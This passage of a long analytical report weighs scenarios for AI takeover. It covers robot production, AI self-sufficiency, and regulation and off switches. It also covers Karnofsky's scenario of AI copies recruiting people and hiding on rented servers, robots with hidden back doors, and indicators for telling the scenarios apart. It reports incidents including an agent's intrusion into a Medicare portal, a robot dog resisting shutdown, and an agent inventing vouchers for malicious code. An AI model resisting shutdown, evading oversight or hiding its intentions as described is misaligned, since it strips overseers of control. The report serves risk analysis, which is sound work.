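People who see the danger and have a working switch may still decide not to use it, because stopping a fleet has a cost, $C$. If the alarm is real with probability $p$, and a real attack would do harm $H$, stopping makes sense when $pH > C$. For example, if halting the delivery robots for a day costs $2 million and an attack would do $200 million of harm, the company should stop the robots for any alarm with more than a 1 percent chance of being real.

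But a company may expect to pay for only a share $s$ of the harm, and if it considers only its own losses it will wait until

$$p\,s\,H > C$$

If the share is a tenth, the company will keep the robots running until the chance of an attack reaches 10 percent. It will do so even if it is careful and understands the danger, because it doesn't count the harm to the people the robots would injure.

Stopping a system does more harm once people depend on it. In the first year of robot deliveries, customers can fetch their own shopping if the robots stop. Ten years later, the corner shop may have closed and the drivers may have found other jobs, so stopping the robots would leave housebound people without food. A smaller version of this problem came up in the Medicare case. The portal only published statistics, but Information Age reports that executives discussed the impact of taking it offline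 before agreeing to do so.

Competition makes stopping even harder, because customers and investors can move to a rival that keeps going. PYMNTS described this problem in the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Altman said in August that the whole field would have to agree on shared safety standards, but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

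OpenAI later wrote that it did not believe the industry had solved enough of the safety problem to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, then asked a state court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight, and invited Altman to join the request, according to Engadget. An order against OpenAI alone would force it to stop but leave its competitors free to continue, so stopping would still put it at a disadvantage.

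The 2026 pauses show that a developer will sometimes accept the losses from stopping for days or weeks. None of the pauses interrupted a service that people needed for daily life.

### Rules for AI-driven robots

Laws can change this calculation by making a company pay for more of the harm, or they can require a way to stop the machine. Perlo and colleagues examined how American, EU and British rules would apply to civilian robots run by AI. They found that rules on physical safety were firmest for familiar machines, such as cars, drones and factory robots.

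Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company, usually the manufacturer or fleet operator, takes over the driver's legal liability while a car drives itself. In Germany, the "keeper" of a highly automated car, who is roughly its owner, is liable for injuries even if they weren't careless. Perlo and colleagues object that holding the keeper liable overlooks the manufacturer and whoever last updated the software. If a faulty update went out to 10,000 robots, those two would be the obvious candidates for liability.

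A general-purpose robot is harder to regulate because it isn't confined to one setting or task. The EU's Machinery Regulation, passed in 2023, covers emergency stops and forbids a machine to act beyond its "defined task and movement space". That rule suits a robot arm behind a fence, but a humanoid that can enter any home and take on any chore hardly has a defined task. Existing consumer-safety laboratories test things like materials and locks, and Perlo and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect them to judge such a robot. It wasn't clear which regulator should judge it instead. Few reliable safety tests for AI-driven robots existed, and no law required companies to run them.

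The rules for robots already in use were also vague. The Machinery Regulation requires that it be possible "at all times to correct the machinery", but Perlo and colleagues ask whether this means changing a robot's actions as they happen or sending it an update later. In the delivery example, the correction could come after 11 minutes or after several days, depending on the answer. They also ask who would be watching. It could be the owner, the government or a private company, perhaps one that uses AI itself.

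One of their complaints is that the Machinery Regulation requires companies to keep certain safety records for a year while the EU's AI Act requires at least six months. They call this contradictory, but a company that keeps its records for a year satisfies both.

Changes since then have done little to make a misbehaving robot easier to stop. The Machinery Regulation applies only from January 2027. The American import restrictions of July 2026 don't require American robots to have a dependable off switch.

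Australia, which Perlo and colleagues did not study, has responded most directly to an AI agent acting on its own. According to Head Topics, the OpenAI agent's intrusion broke no current Australian law. The government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the case. It plans to create a regulator that can test models and punish companies, and to require incidents to be reported within a time limit. It may also make it a crime to fail to prevent a model from causing harm.

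The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out that until then companies can decide whether to disclose such incidents, though OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they would welcome compulsory reporting. A strict deadline would have shortened the 29 days that OpenAI took to report the Medicare break-in, but not the 54 days before that, when the company didn't know about it.

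## Whether a hostile system needs robots, and whether it could last without people

If people fail to stop a hostile system in time, they might still outlast it. To fight a long war, the system would need either people to keep working for it or *self-sufficiency*, the ability of machines to power, repair and reproduce themselves without human labour.

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR proposes a strict test, which is whether AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach this point within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at under 10 percent within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, is mostly about physical work.

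### What the machines would have to maintain

Cotra's list of the work robots would have to do, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, starts with maintaining the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. To grow, the system would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants. Some of this work is much more urgent than the rest. The times in the table are rough guesses.

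| What has to keep working | Work that people do now | When trouble starts if they stop |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants | Deliver fuel, repair pumps and turbines | Hours to weeks |
| Electricity grid | Clear fallen trees, replace failed equipment | Hours to months |
| Data centres | Replace servers and cooling pumps | Weeks to months |
| Robots | Replace worn motors, gears and batteries | Months |
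| Chip factories | Adjust and repair the machines, supply pure chemicals | Years, because existing chips keep working |
| Mines | Dig up and refine quartz, copper and lithium | Years, if there is enough stock and scrap |

A system could therefore start a war without a chip factory, as long as it got one before too many of its chips failed. A Skynet-style outcome requires less than Cotra's test does, but a 30-year war like the one in the films would require almost as much.

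Chip factories may be the hardest part to take over. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity could need decades to restart production, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial incentive to train AI on this knowledge, since the world is short of chips. She adds that a sufficiently capable AI could also work it out by trial and error, doing the job badly at first. The financial incentive is weaker for the obscure suppliers further up the chain, where automation would earn much less. For those she relies on general-purpose robots.

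### One failed transformer

Suppose lightning destroys the large transformer that supplies a data centre. The transformer, which had copper coils around a steel core in a tank of oil, lowered the voltage from long-distance power lines to a level the site could use.

Protective equipment first disconnects the transformer in a fraction of a second, without human help. A crew then drives out, makes the site safe, takes oil samples and tests the coils. If the coils have burned, the owner usually needs a new transformer.

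Manufacturers design most large transformers for a particular site and build them to order, and in recent years buyers have often waited two years or more. One factory makes the special steel for the core, and others make the copper wire and the insulating paper. Workers wind the coils, largely by hand, then assemble the transformer, dry it in an oven and test it at high voltage.

The new transformer can weigh more than 200 tonnes. A haulage company has to check every bridge on the route and arrange road closures. At the data centre, a crew removes the old transformer, slides the new one onto its foundation, attaches the terminals and radiators, pumps out the air and fills the tank with oil. Engineers test it again before they switch it on.

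An AI could already help with the design and the paperwork, but the job needs skilled manual work in half a dozen places. Lee wrote in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that few if any robots could fix overhead power lines or replace failing servers.

The failure of one transformer wouldn't defeat a hostile system. Large data centres usually have a second one, and the system could take another from a town it didn't need to power. If most people were dead, thousands of transformers on the grid would be unused. They could postpone the need for a transformer factory for many years, but people or machines would still have to move each 200-tonne transformer.

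### How many robots there are

Humanoid robots matter here because they could, in principle, use human repair crews' tools, ladders and vehicles. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) gives a separate count of 14,400 from China, or 84.7 percent of the total, which implies about 17,000 worldwide.

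The estimates for the first half of 2026 are much further apart. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives the lowest, about 19,100 worldwide, up from 5,100 a year earlier. ChinaTechNews (2026) attributes that count to the research firm Smart Analytics Global and compares it with more than 22,000 from another firm, Counterpoint Research, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. 廖 reports the highest, more than 40,000 from China alone, which the head of another industry group announced.

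That group didn't disclose how it counted. Some of the spread could come from mixing up robots built, shipped and sold, but Unitree's figures suggest this effect is small. In 2025 Unitree built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and recorded sales of 5,215. The counts for AgiBot, the largest maker, don't differ enough to explain the spread either. TechNode reports 8,400 for the half-year, and Global Times (2026) reports 9,700.

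Most of the disagreement is therefore probably about smaller companies, or about what counts as a humanoid. Some counts might include a robot with a head and two arms on a wheeled base, while others might not. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, and a research firm could easily miss some of them. But the highest count would require companies other than AgiBot and Unitree to have shipped about 25,000 robots, five times as many as the lowest count implies. An industry group also has an interest in reporting a large number.

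Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The growth came mainly from robots that serve the public in shops, amusement parks and public transport. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong amusement parks in China by the end of the year. Unitree sells mostly to schools and researchers. Galbot has robots in daily use in pharmacies, but most of the work in factories and warehouses was still experimental. TechNode's figure that over 70 percent of shipments had "industrial and commercial" uses doesn't show how many robots do industrial work, because greeting visitors to a theme park is also a commercial use.

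Other robots are far more numerous. Denain and Rivière put production in 2025 at 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuums, 16 million drones, 570,000 robotic arms and 81,000 four-legged robots. The drones could do a lot of damage, but none of these machines could replace the transformer crew.

### From 50,000 humanoids a year to 50 million

At Counterpoint's pace, makers would ship a little over 50,000 humanoids in 2026. Suppose production then grows 2.8 times a year, as American production of fighter planes did during the Second World War. The time it takes to reach 50 million a year is

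$$t = \frac{\ln(50{,}000{,}000 / 50{,}000)}{\ln 2.8} \approx 6.7 \text{ years}$$

Production would pass a million humanoids in the third year and 20 million in the sixth. After seven years, the makers would have built about 105 million in total. Lee thinks replacing human labour would take between 100 million and a billion.

How long this would take depends heavily on the growth rate. Humanoid production has recently doubled every six months, and at that pace it would take five years. It would take ten years if production doubled once a year, and 26 if it grew by 30 percent a year. Denain and Rivière call the recent pace anomalous, because growing fast from a few hundred robots is easy and most buyers have wanted them for research or marketing.

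A shortage of gearboxes could break the trend first. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, so each major joint of a humanoid needs a precise gearbox called a reducer. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's output of reducers could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry bought any. In the example, production would reach that limit in a little over two years. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and suppliers' current plans imply four times the current output by 2030, but the example would need about six times.

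A company in a hurry can build a factory in six to nine months in China, but in most Western countries it takes two years or more. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, so 50 million would require about 100.

Denain and Rivière also estimated how many humanoids could be made each year if demand for robots suddenly became enormous at the end of 2027. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible. Anything above 15 million would need unusual luck.

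Demand for humanoids could also fail to appear. Melonie Wise, a robotics executive, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* that a stopped production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute, so many factories want machines that work 99.99 percent of the time, which allows less than an hour of failure a year. Lee doubts that factories will buy many humanoids, because a cheaper specialised robot can often do 95 to 99 percent of a job and leave the rest to a person. If he is right, robots could become common throughout the world and still depend on people everywhere.

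### Robots that build robots

These estimates assume that people build the robots. Once robots can do factory work, they could build more robots, which could build more factories. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, called this an "industrial explosion" in 2025. In their account, AI first directs human workers, then robots replace the workers, and nanotechnology may eventually speed up growth further.

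*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast industry could grow without human workers. Damon Binder started with US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He added the robots and computers that would replace the workers, then calculated how fast all the industries could grow together if they reinvested their output in expansion. He found that production would double about once a year, or in well under two years if he allowed for construction delays.

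Economies don't grow like this now because a new factory is useless without workers to run it. People therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce. If companies could manufacture workers too, they could reinvest far more. Binder finds that such an economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested just half its output.

Binder's calculation assumes general AI that costs no more than human workers and can control robots well. Robot performance in the 2026 tests is a long way from that. Growth would also start slowly. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double, and total production several years, because the world has so few of the necessary machines.

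The usual objection about materials does little to weaken his argument. Mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so it could become much more expensive with little effect on growth. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double. But the tables group similar products together, so they would not reveal a shortage of one special kind of gearbox.

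Binder also considers tasks that robots cannot do. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. That is a good answer to the claim that growth would stall, but it doesn't establish self-sufficiency, because even an economy 20 times the size of today's would stop without people to do the remaining tasks.

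An even faster estimate comes from Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, who looks at car factories. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, and a humanoid weighs about 80. If converted factories were half as efficient at making robots, measured by weight, they could make

$$\frac{90{,}000{,}000 \times 1{,}500}{80} \times 0.5 \approx 840 \text{ million}$$

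robots a year. Benjamin Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks it might take under five years. He expects demand on that scale because a robot could eventually cost less than a dollar an hour to run, though he says demand would be lower if the robots worked poorly.

Weight is a poor guide to how hard something is to make. Denain and Rivière's design uses six planetary reducers per humanoid, so building a billion humanoids a year would take 6 billion reducers. The world makes about 3 million a year. Todd acknowledges that a single component could hold up production, and one of his readers objected that the flow of materials is usually a bigger problem than the factory. Todd calculates that without the car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years, with output doubling every year. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times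 faster than any in history.

### Taking over without robots

Many people who worry about AI think the danger doesn't depend on robots. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that software with only human-level abilities could be dangerous simply because there could be so many copies of it. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it, so he estimated that its developer could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He compared them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

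In Karnofsky's scenario, the copies make money by trading or selling inventions. They use payments, threats or promises of good treatment later to recruit people, who rent servers and buy property in their own names. The authorities may not notice anything wrong, because on paper the sites belong to humans. This is also his answer to people who say they would just unplug the machine, since they would first have to find all of it. He assumes that the copies would be hostile and cooperate with one another, but doesn't try to show this in the essay.

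Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar case on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their page *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* points out that crime bosses have run their empires from prison. When OpenAI withdrew the model GPT-4o, many users demanded it back without being prompted by the model. Another language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent system might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

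The people in the parade episode thought they were only going to a parade, so it doesn't show that people would knowingly help an AI attack anyone. But someone who has been deceived might help without knowing it, as a driver might by delivering a sealed crate without asking what was in it. Deception can also fail. In the British tests of 2026, an agent invented people to vouch for its malicious code, but a human maintainer still rejected it.

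RAND's extinction study examined how an AI could kill everyone directly. The Existential Risk Observatory replied that an AI could take control first, then take as long as it liked to do anything else. It argued that conquerors seldom need to kill many people to take control, and gave the example of Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and after which the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered.

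The comparison is a good reply to RAND, but it leaves out the German army, which had already invaded and was ready to occupy the country. An AI that destroyed a city from a data centre would still need someone to patrol the next city. It could hire or coerce soldiers, but they might desert if they found out they were working for an AI.

### Whether dependence gives people a veto

If a hostile system still needs people to repair its power lines, those people could refuse. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are currently needed to keep the world's AI systems running, though nobody has counted them. It would be very hard to threaten or bribe that many people for long.

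The number of people a hostile system needs may fall. Cotra warns that once it is down to thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or frightened helpers would be enough. Lee doubts that it will fall so far, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. If a machine breaks down at a mine in Chile, someone has to be there to fix it. But he accepts that an AI could in principle run a society by telling people what to do through earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

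Refusing is also difficult, because a power plant that supplies a hostile AI would supply hospitals and the engineers' own families too. The engineers could keep working without supporting the AI or even knowing about it. Disconnecting only the data centres would be much better than shutting down the grid, but people would need to know which data centres to disconnect.

The Dutch railway strike of 1944 is also a discouraging example. In September about 30,000 railway workers in the occupied Netherlands stopped work to help the advancing Allies. The Germans brought in their own staff to run military trains, which mattered most to them. For several weeks they also blocked food shipments to the west of the country, and the people there couldn't replace that food. The blockade was one cause of the famine that killed about 20,000 people that winter. An AI with no robots would have fewer replacement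 workers than the Germans had, so a similar strike would hurt it more.

People would also have to want to refuse to work for the AI. A satirical passage in Live Science describes an AI that plans to make humans build its chip factories and server farms. People already build such facilities voluntarily, and they might never strike against an AI that kept paying them well.

One of Lee's readers suggested banning robots that can do the jobs only people can do now, so that computers would still need people. Binder's argument about regulation suggests this would be difficult, because if one country banned the robots, a neighbour would grow rich from them. Preventing that would take an agreement among nearly all countries.

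Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that a superintelligent system would keep people because they are useful. They note in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of *If Anyone Builds It*, that a person and a chess program together now play worse than the program alone. Their argument is plausible for a system that can build whatever it needs. A system that depends on people to replace its electrical transformers has a practical reason to keep those people alive, but only until its robots can do the job.

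In 2026 the veto would probably prevent a hostile system from lasting for decades. It offers little protection against an attack that is over in a week, because power plants and chips would keep working that long with very little help.

### Software first or robots first

AI could become far better than people at mental work while robots are still clumsy. A hostile system would then have to act through people and money, and build its robots later. Alternatively, companies could deploy capable robots widely for commercial reasons before any system turned against its operators.

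| | Software first | Robots first |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Possibly months after a breakthrough in AI | Probably years, even at wartime growth rates |
| Visibility | Low while the system acts through hired people and rented servers | High, because factories and shipments are hard to hide |
| Reversibility | Good if people find the system early, poor once copies have spread | Good while robots are few, poor once daily life depends on them |

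Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that he expects superintelligent systems to put their resources into robotics once their lack of bodies limits them, and to create a robot economy within months. That looks too fast unless the robots already exist. Converting a car plant takes six to ten months in the United States, according to Denain and Rivière, and the gearbox makers would have to expand at the same time. Superintelligent planning might shorten this, but cutting steel and installing machines would still take time.

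During those months the system would depend on people who could turn against it, and its orders for factories and gearboxes would attract attention. But it could present the orders as ordinary business purchases, and in a robot boom many other buyers would be placing similar ones.

A gradual build-up of robots gives governments years to set rules for updates and off switches, but they can't tell from the robots' appearance what the software will do. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could help unsuspecting people manufacture robots with hidden back doors. Control of the robots could then change in one night, even after years of visible production.

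## What evidence would tell the scenarios apart

Factory output can show how many robots a hostile system might one day command, but not whether their software has a hidden back door. Other observations would be better evidence of where events are heading, and which ones are useful depends on the scenarios being compared.

### Five scenarios

In the first scenario, *slow integration*, robots and AI agents spread gradually, and people contain the accidents that result. For example, if a delivery robot hurts someone, the company recalls the fleet and a regulator tightens the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something like this.

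In *human-directed force*, people use machines against other people, and the machines do what the person in command wants. For example, a government sends drones over a border, or a criminal steals a fleet of vans.

In an *accidental war*, two countries' automated defences answer each other faster than either government can follow. Each system obeys its owner's rules.

In a *software takeover*, an AI system escapes its developers' control and gains power by hacking, trading, and persuading or hiring people. It uses robots only later, if at all.

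In a *robot takeover*, a system turns robots, vehicles or weapons against the people responsible for it and overpowers them directly, as Skynet does.

A robot takeover is the clearest Skynet-style outcome. A software takeover becomes one if the system pays militias to fight or provokes a war.

The scenarios can also follow one another. An AI agent could fake an attack to set off an accidental war, and ten years of slow integration could come before any of the other four. Signs of slow integration in 2026 are therefore weak evidence against a robot takeover in 2040.

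### What makes an observation useful

A wet pavement is poor evidence of rain if a street-cleaning truck has just gone past. A wet roof is much better evidence, because the truck doesn't wash roofs.

Heuer (1999) turned this idea into a procedure in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles first written for CIA analysts. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer tells analysts to list the possible explanations and then judge the "diagnosticity" of each piece of evidence, meaning how well it distinguishes between the explanations. An observation that is equally likely under every explanation has no diagnosticity, however alarming it looks. Heuer also warns that people are bad at thinking of all the possibilities, so events may follow a sixth scenario that nobody has listed.

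The *likelihood ratio* puts a number on this. Let $R$ be a robot takeover, $S$ slow integration and $E$ the observation:

$$\frac{P(R \mid E)}{P(S \mid E)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(E \mid R)}{P(E \mid S)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the observation is under each scenario. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose someone considers only two scenarios, a robot takeover and slow integration, and gives the takeover a 1 percent chance. A warehouse company then sends its robots a verified order to stop. The robots confirm the order, keep working, and block the door to the main power switch with a pallet. Suppose the chance of seeing such an incident in a given year is 40 percent if the world is heading for a robot takeover, and 2 percent under slow integration, because bugs sometimes cause bizarre behaviour. The likelihood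 ratio is therefore 20, which raises the odds of a takeover from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17 percent.

These inputs are invented, but the calculation shows that a scenario can remain improbable despite strong evidence if it was improbable enough to begin with. A second incident with the same ratio would raise the probability to about 80 percent, but only if it were independent of the first. Incidents at two warehouses that use the same model with the same bug would not be independent, so the second would add little evidence.

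A year without such an incident would lower the probability from 1 percent to about 0.6 percent. The drop may be smaller, because a capable system might hide its intentions. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that a misaligned system with long-term goals could have good reason to behave well long after people start using it. If hiding cut the chance of an incident from 40 percent to 5 percent, a year without one would barely lower the probability.

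Rising robot sales are weak evidence of a coming robot takeover, because companies buy robots that do useful work, whatever the robots might do ten years later. If sales had a 90 percent chance of rising on the way to a robot takeover and an 80 percent chance under slow integration, a rise would be 1.125 times as likely in the first case as in the second. Seeing one would raise a 1 percent estimate of the chance of a robot takeover to about 1.1 percent. A lasting fall in sales would be more informative. With the same figures, it would halve the odds of a robot takeover relative to slow integration, though it would do little to rule out a software takeover.

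The warehouse incident is useful because its details rule out the innocent explanations. One is that the stop signal never arrived, in which case the robot is just broken. Another is that the robot had conflicting orders. Palisade Research's robot dog sometimes prevented its own shutdown, but it also had orders to keep patrolling. The same behaviour would be far more worrying in ordinary service, after the owner had made clear that stopping came first.

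### Ten indicators

Most of the readings in the table come from experiments and incidents already described. The figure for software tasks comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly questions AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The values in the last column are judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one should choose another before seeing the next reading.

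| Indicator | Latest reading | Scenario the reading favours | Value that should change a reader's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots' success on unfamiliar tasks | 35 percent with altered objects or instructions in a simple test | Slow integration | 90 percent in homes and workplaces new to the robot |
| Human hours per robot hour | About 1 when a person steers, as with most armed ground robots in Ukraine | Slow integration or human-directed force | 0.01, or one person for 100 robots |
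| Share of repairs done by machines | Near zero for power lines and servers, in Timothy Lee's judgement | Slow integration | Half the repairs at a working power plant or data centre |
| Devices under one command without an independent cut-off | Nearly 7,000 DJI vacuums obeyed one stranger, but owners could switch them off by hand | Slow integration | 10,000 vehicles or armed robots that only their own software can stop |
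| Robots that persist after a stop order | A robot dog in 3 of 10 trials, with conflicting instructions | Robot takeover, weakly | One confirmed case in ordinary service, with clear instructions |
| AI agents acting together without permission | About 700 in the Hugging Face attack | Software takeover | Agents that resume after a clear order to stop, or that run where their developer can't reach them |
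| Time from incident to detection | From 15 minutes to as much as 54 days, both at OpenAI | Slow integration at the short end, software takeover at the long end | Always under an hour for a year, or still days once agents direct vehicles |
| Weapons that need no human approval | Some drones in Ukraine finish an attack alone after a person picks the target | Human-directed force or accidental war | Thousands of drones that pick their own targets, or automatic counterattacks across a border |
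| Length of software task AI completes 80 percent of the time | 1.5 hours in April 2026 | Software takeover, weakly | 40 hours, a working week |
| Time a system stays off for safety reasons | 11 days for OpenAI's training | Slow integration | A week without a service that customers depend on |

The first row covers unfamiliar tasks because a robot can do well on familiar ones through repetition. Even a score of 90 percent wouldn't show who would use the robots. It would make both human-directed force and a robot takeover more likely, and would mainly be evidence against the idea that machines will stay too clumsy for either.

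A count of the human hours a robot needs has to include everyone who keeps it running. A company can make a humanoid look independent by having someone steer it from another room, and a robot that works alone during the day may still need a technician for the whole evening.

An independent cut-off is one the fleet's software can't disable, such as a physical switch or a separately controlled power supply. The threshold of 10,000 comes from the delivery-robot example, in which the robots injured 5,000 people an hour.

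Detection times look better than they are because they leave out incidents that no one has found. The best check would be for outsiders to stage harmless break-ins and record how many the company notices and how fast.

The figure for software tasks is already out of date, because METR, which measures these task lengths, added a newer model in May. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave AI a 50% chance of reaching eight-hour tasks by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037. A long task length mostly shows skill, which is also compatible with slow integration, so it is more informative when read with the first row. If AI could do a week of programming unaided while robots still failed at most unfamiliar tasks, a hostile system would have much more to gain from software than from robots.

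The spread of autonomous weapons would be weak evidence for any one scenario over the others, because it would give governments more force to use, leave less time to stop an accidental war, and give a rogue system weapons to take over.

In the last row, a longer time is reassuring. Governments can also force a system off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that on 12 June 2026 the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models already in use. In the survey it reports, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would block or limit an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

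### Carlsmith's chain of probabilities

Indicators show which way to adjust a probability, but a reader needs a starting probability. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, produced the best-known detailed estimate in 2021. Like the argument from convergence, it uses six premises, but they are different ones. Each percentage is his probability for a premise, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

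1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would let them do: 65 percent.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them: 80 percent.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40 percent.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65 percent.
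5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40 percent.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential: 95 percent.

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

Multiplying the probabilities Carlsmith gives all his premises produces an overall estimate of about 5 percent. Multiplying only the first four gives 13.5 percent, his implied probability that AI that seeks power will cause a trillion dollars of damage. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

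He treated these figures as rough. When he entered the lowest and highest values he found reasonable, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood. He also noted that most people he discussed the subject with, including friends and colleagues, were already worried about it.

Carlsmith doesn't mention robots in any of his premises. Most of what he is estimating could happen through a software takeover, so his 5 percent is not an estimate of how likely a Skynet is.

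### The objection to long chains

Eliezer Yudkowsky has criticised this way of estimating as the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith himself lists three ways a long chain can make the estimate too low.

People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each extra premise lowers the product of their probability estimates more than it should. Suppose six premises should each be given a probability of 95 percent, but a cautious forecaster never goes above 80 percent. The correct product is about 74 percent, but the forecaster gets 26 percent.

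People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they estimate the chance of a later one. Someone might give a 30 percent chance that a hostile system will command competent robots and a 10 percent chance that people will fail to stop a hostile system, and multiply these to get 3 percent. But a system that can run thousands of robots is probably also good at avoiding shutdown. If the chance of failing to stop such a system is 40 percent, the combined chance is 12 percent. The premises of the argument from convergence depend on each other in the same way.

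The conclusion can also be true even if some of the premises are false. For example, a Skynet with missiles wouldn't need access to phones. Carlsmith therefore regards the product of his premises' probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for other routes.

These are good reasons to distrust a low product, but they don't show that the true figure is high. Some events do need many things to go wrong, and a short argument can hide that. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He considered this a weak check because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

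### What the surveys asked

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024, before the incidents of summer 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023. The mean was 18.3 percent.

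Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences it used to find participants. The wording of the questions also matters a great deal. The researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098.

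Survey results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending an event at Harvard University nearly the same question about extinction or loss of power. Their average estimate before the event was about 50 percent, but people who are already worried are more likely to attend such an event.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a different question in May and June 2026. Its panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of the world's people die within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030:

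| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is only a capable assistant | 0.08 percent | 1 percent | 2 percent |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work | 1 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent |

The two rows differ partly on whether machines can do physical work, so how well robots do unfamiliar tasks would help show which row to use. The figures include disasters that people cause deliberately with AI.

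The median expert on the same panel gave a 62 percent chance of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems, any of which could lead to such a disaster without a machine turning against people.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives far more alarming percentages than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, but the two disagree much less than they appear to because the paper defines catastrophe broadly. Its 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changes. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina, which Carlsmith says cost about $160 billion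 in 2021 dollars, would qualify on financial losses alone. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, serious enough damage to democracy or privacy also counted.

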